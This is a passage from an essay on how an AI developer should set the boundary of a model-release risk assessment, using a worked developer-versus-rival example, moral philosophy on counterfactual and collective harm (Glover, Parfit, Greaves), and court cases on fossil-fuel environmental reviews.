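- They may choose any option unless another beats it under every probability in the range. Both releasing and holding back are then permissible.
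- They may choose an option only if no other beats it under any of those probabilities. Neither is then permissible.
- If the probabilities disagree, there is no fact of the matter about which option is permissible.

Greaves thinks the last view best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. But she points out that choosing a job or going to war has the same structure, and that most people learn to live with some arbitrariness in ordinary decisions.

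Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that Greaves's simple and complex cases really differ, and concludes that she is too optimistic. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we know little about their distant results. According to *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay that borrows Lenman's title, high stakes that we cannot see do not undermine ordinary expected-value verdicts. The reason, according to the handout from MIT, is that saving a life is worth just as much when other lives may also be at stake.

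The rule still works if the assessor treats the two kinds of unknown effect differently. The assessor can leave an effect outside the boundary if nobody has any reason to expect it to go one way rather than the other. Effects with serious arguments on both sides belong inside, and if they are large enough to reverse the verdict, the assessor should report that the analysis is inconclusive. Holding back isn't automatically the cautious choice in that case, because the consequences of slowing the industry down are just as hard to judge.

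### Count only what would not have happened anyway

Under this rule, the developer counts only 3 of the 12 units of harm, because criminals would cause the other 9 with the rival's model. It must treat benefits the same way, counting only 5 of the 10 units. If it adjusted only the harm, it would report a net benefit of 7 instead of 2.

The reasoning resembles a familiar excuse that Glover discusses in his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (cited here in Polish translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003). A scientist who is offered work on chemical weapons thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but reasons that someone else will take the job if they refuse. Glover observes that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same defence.

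Glover also discusses harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral qualms, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. To avoid the absurd conclusion that the bandits did no harm, Glover proposes a principle of divisibility: if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it.

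So a company can't dismiss its share of a gradual harm as too small to matter. But the principle doesn't refute the scientist's argument, because refusing the job would leave the amount of weapons research unchanged. Nor does it refute the developer's, if criminals really would do 9 units of harm without its model. Glover also limits the principle to harms that come in degrees, which excludes cases like an election, where one more vote for a candidate who has already won makes no difference to the result.

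Glover answers the scientist by appealing to side effects. Someone who refuses the job can do useful research instead, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Taking part may also feed what Glover calls a spiral, in which each person who takes part makes others more likely to do so. Similarly, a developer that holds back can put its engineers on other work, and its example may make the next company hesitate. These effects depend on the developer's choice, so the rule already requires the developer to count them. Glover admits that in some cases side effects will favour taking the job.

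Parfit once thought that an assessor also had to count what people do together. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed. Neither man shortened the victim's life, because the other's shot would have been enough. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses the view he took in 1984, that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. By 1988 he had changed his mind. In his draft, he argues that we need to consider only the effects of single acts, provided we judge people by what they had reason to believe. Each gunman acted wrongly if he expected his own shot to kill. If they had agreed to shoot, each also acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to fire.

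On this later view, the developer has to consider how likely its rival is to hold back too. If the rival also withdrew its model, holding back would prevent all 12 units of harm and give up all 10 units of benefit, making it better than release by 2 units. Let q be the probability that the rival withdraws its model, whatever the developer decides. Holding back is better if 2q is greater than 2(1 − q), that is, if q is above one half. Parfit says that when holding back sacrifices nothing, even the slightest chance that enough others will join in is a sufficient reason to try.

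If there is no such chance, *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) defends the excuse. It argues that restraint certain to achieve nothing is pointless, and that the fault lies with those determined to cause the harm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why this can still seem unsatisfactory. An act may look wrong because the results are bad when enough people do the same, yet consequentialism can't condemn it if it makes no difference by itself. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls this the problem of collective impact and proposes that an act can help to prevent a harm even if it makes no difference. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that this solution fails by Nefsky's own standards.

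Some courts have dealt with the problem by changing the test. Courts normally use a "but-for" test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had taken precautions, because at least four of the five would have had to take them to prevent the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would drop the but-for test in this case and hold every company liable.

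Williams and colleagues think AI companies may face a similar legal risk, though they don't attempt a full analysis. The case could be strongest against a company that introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor, since it could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

We can therefore soundly predict what a decision will change by counting only what would not have happened without it. But this is a poor way to assign responsibility, because all five mining companies can use it to avoid responsibility at the same time. A developer might be right to release its model and still owe something to the victims of attacks that used it.

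### Ask what would follow if every developer did the same

The year is worth −2 if both developers offer their models and 0 if neither does, so this test favours holding back, although release is better by 2 when the rival's conduct is held fixed. Anthropic's February 2026 definition of absolute risk is a version of this test.

The test captures the combined effect that marginal figures leave out, but its result depends on how the assessor describes the act, as the philosopher David Lyons pointed out. "What if everyone broke their promises?" is a different question from "What if everyone broke a promise when a life depended on it?" Lyons argued that the description has to cover everything that affects the consequences, including what other people are doing. Glover applies this to the chemical weapons job, where the question becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist accepted such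 a job whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take it. The amount of weapons research would stay the same, so the test gives the same answer as asking about one scientist.

A developer could likewise describe its policy as "release only when a rival already offers a similar model". If every company had followed this policy from the start, none could have released first, and neither model would be on sale. Once one company has broken it, however, all the others may release similar models under it.

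Leaving other people's conduct out of the description can be worse. Glover's example is a country that disarms because the world would be safer if every country did, and is destroyed because no other country follows. Parfit makes the same point with a case from the philosopher Donald Regan, in which two people each choose A or B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. Someone who chooses B because it would be best if both did makes things worse if the other person chooses A. Similarly, if the developer holds back alone, it leads to a year worth −4, which is worse than the −2 when both models are on sale.

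Some philosophers have tried to limit which facts about other people the description may include. Glover replies that any version of the test that differs from the ordinary question risks a much worse result, because it leaves out facts that affect what happens.

Parfit's solution is to ask both what I should do, taking your choice as part of my circumstances, and what we should do, where your choice is part of what we are deciding. Each of us may have done the best we could given the other's choice, even though together we could have done better. A risk assessment can likewise report both the +2, for a developer deciding about this release, and the −2, for a government deciding whether to restrict all such models.

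### Count what the law makes the developer answer for

A company could instead count whatever the law requires. People outside the company would then draw the boundary, usually before anyone had tested the model. Judges have had to draw similar boundaries for fossil fuels, in cases about how much a public body must study before it approves a project.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a US appeals court considered four Wyoming coal leases covering about two billion tons of coal. The leases would extend the life of two mines that supplied roughly a fifth of the country's output. The Bureau, a federal agency, had compared granting the leases with refusing them and concluded that carbon emissions would be much the same either way, because power stations would buy coal elsewhere. The court held that this assumption had no support in the evidence and that the Bureau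 had acted unlawfully by relying on it. It reasoned that taking so much cheap coal off the market would raise the price, and some power stations would switch to other fuels. The court ordered the Bureau to revise its analysis but did not cancel the leases.

*Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024) concerned an English council that had allowed a company to drill four more oil wells. The company's environmental statement covered emissions from the site but not from burning the oil. The site was expected to produce about 3.3 million tonnes of oil, which would release more than 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned. The UK Supreme Court ruled by three to two that the council's decision was unlawful. The majority held that these emissions were effects of the project, even though they would occur elsewhere, because everyone agreed that the oil would be burned and the emissions were easy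 to estimate. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, contrasted oil with steel, which has so many possible uses that nobody could meaningfully estimate the emissions from using it. The dissenting judges thought that emissions from burning the oil were a matter for national policy, not for a local council.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved it after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court had found the study inadequate because it did not fully examine the extra drilling in Utah or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast.

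All eight justices who took part disagreed with the lower court. The majority held that an agency must study the effects of the project before it, but not the effects of separate projects, even when those effects are foreseeable. The Board had no authority over oil wells or refineries. The majority also told courts to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope of its review. Three justices reached the same result on narrower grounds, reasoning that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of harm from the oil it would carry.

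The coal case is the most relevant to the invented release, because the developer's estimate that three quarters of the attacks would happen anyway is the same kind of assumption as the Bureau's. If the developer assumed that all of them would, release would lead by 5 instead of 2. Economists expect partial replacement for fuels. A United Nations report cited in *Finch* found that each barrel of oil left in the ground reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels, so other producers replace 40 to 80 per cent of it. If criminals replaced the developer's model at those rates, the verdict would stay open, because release would win at the upper end and lose at the lower end. Economists can estimate such rates for oil and coal from long records of prices and sales, but there is no comparable record of criminals switching between AI models.

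*Finch* is a weaker guide because buyers burn most of the oil that comes out of a well, while most people who use an AI model never attack anyone. In this respect a general-purpose model is more like steel. Some misuse may be almost certain when a model has millions of users, but the amount can still be hard to estimate.

*Seven County* gives a developer little support for treating criminals' attacks as other people's separate projects. The Board could not control the wells or refineries, whereas a developer can limit what people do with its model unless it chooses to publish the weights.

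All three rulings concern what public bodies must study. They don't settle whether a project should go ahead or who must pay for the damage. A council that has counted the emissions from burning oil may still approve the wells.

A court may also leave out even a large effect because another body is responsible for it, as other authorities are for regulating oil wells in Utah. If no authority is responsible for how one AI release affects rivals' haste, a company that counts only its legal responsibilities will ignore this effect, and so may everyone else. Statutes also have gaps. If criminals closely supervised all their attacks, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would normally exclude those attacks. The developer could then leave out the harm entirely, and release would lead by 5.

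The company can reply that a legal boundary, even an incomplete one, is harder to move than one it has drawn itself. This is a good reason for a developer to count at least what the law covers, but it doesn't justify leaving out anything else the developer knows could reverse its verdict.

### Who draws the boundary, and when?

Someone who already knows which verdict they want can usually find a boundary that produces it. The developer's figures allow at least four results.

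| What the assessor counts | Value of release |
|---|---|
| All benefits and all harm from use of the model | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Only the benefits and harm that release adds | 5 − 3 = +2 |
| All benefits, but only the added harm | 10 − 3 = +7 |
| Only the added benefits, but all harm | 5 − 12 = −7 |

The first two comparisons in the table treat benefits and harm consistently, but they answer different questions. The last two are unfair, one in favor of a company that wants to release and the other in favor of its critics. Every number in the table is correct, so checking the measurements would not reveal the unfairness.

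The US Supreme Court could leave the choice of boundary largely to the Surface Transportation Board partly because the Board was not itself applying to build the railway. A developer that assesses its own model is both applicant and judge. But it also knows far more about the model than anyone else, so an outsider who drew the boundary alone might leave out a danger that only the company's engineers had noticed. It would be sensible for the developer to list the effects it knows about and for someone with no stake in the release to decide which ones the assessment must cover. That person also has to be willing to insist that the developer include them. In *Finch*, the council first advised the oil company to consider the warming effect of the oil it would produce, but then accepted a statement from the company that left this out.

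It matters when the boundary is chosen, even if nobody outside the company takes part. Before testing begins, the assessors can write down which harms and benefits they will count, over what period and against what baseline, and which results would change the decision. Anthropic set such a standard in advance for its virus experiment. But in its survey about automated research, it went back to some participants after seeing their answers, so readers have less reason to trust the revised answers.

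A boundary fixed in advance can turn out to be wrong, as a strict cut-off date would have been in Anthropic's August report. Assessors therefore need to be free to change the boundary when they discover something important, but they can publish the verdicts under both the old and new boundaries and explain the change. A developer that first counted all the harm from its model, and later decided to count only the harm that release would add, would then have to publish the −2 beside the +2.
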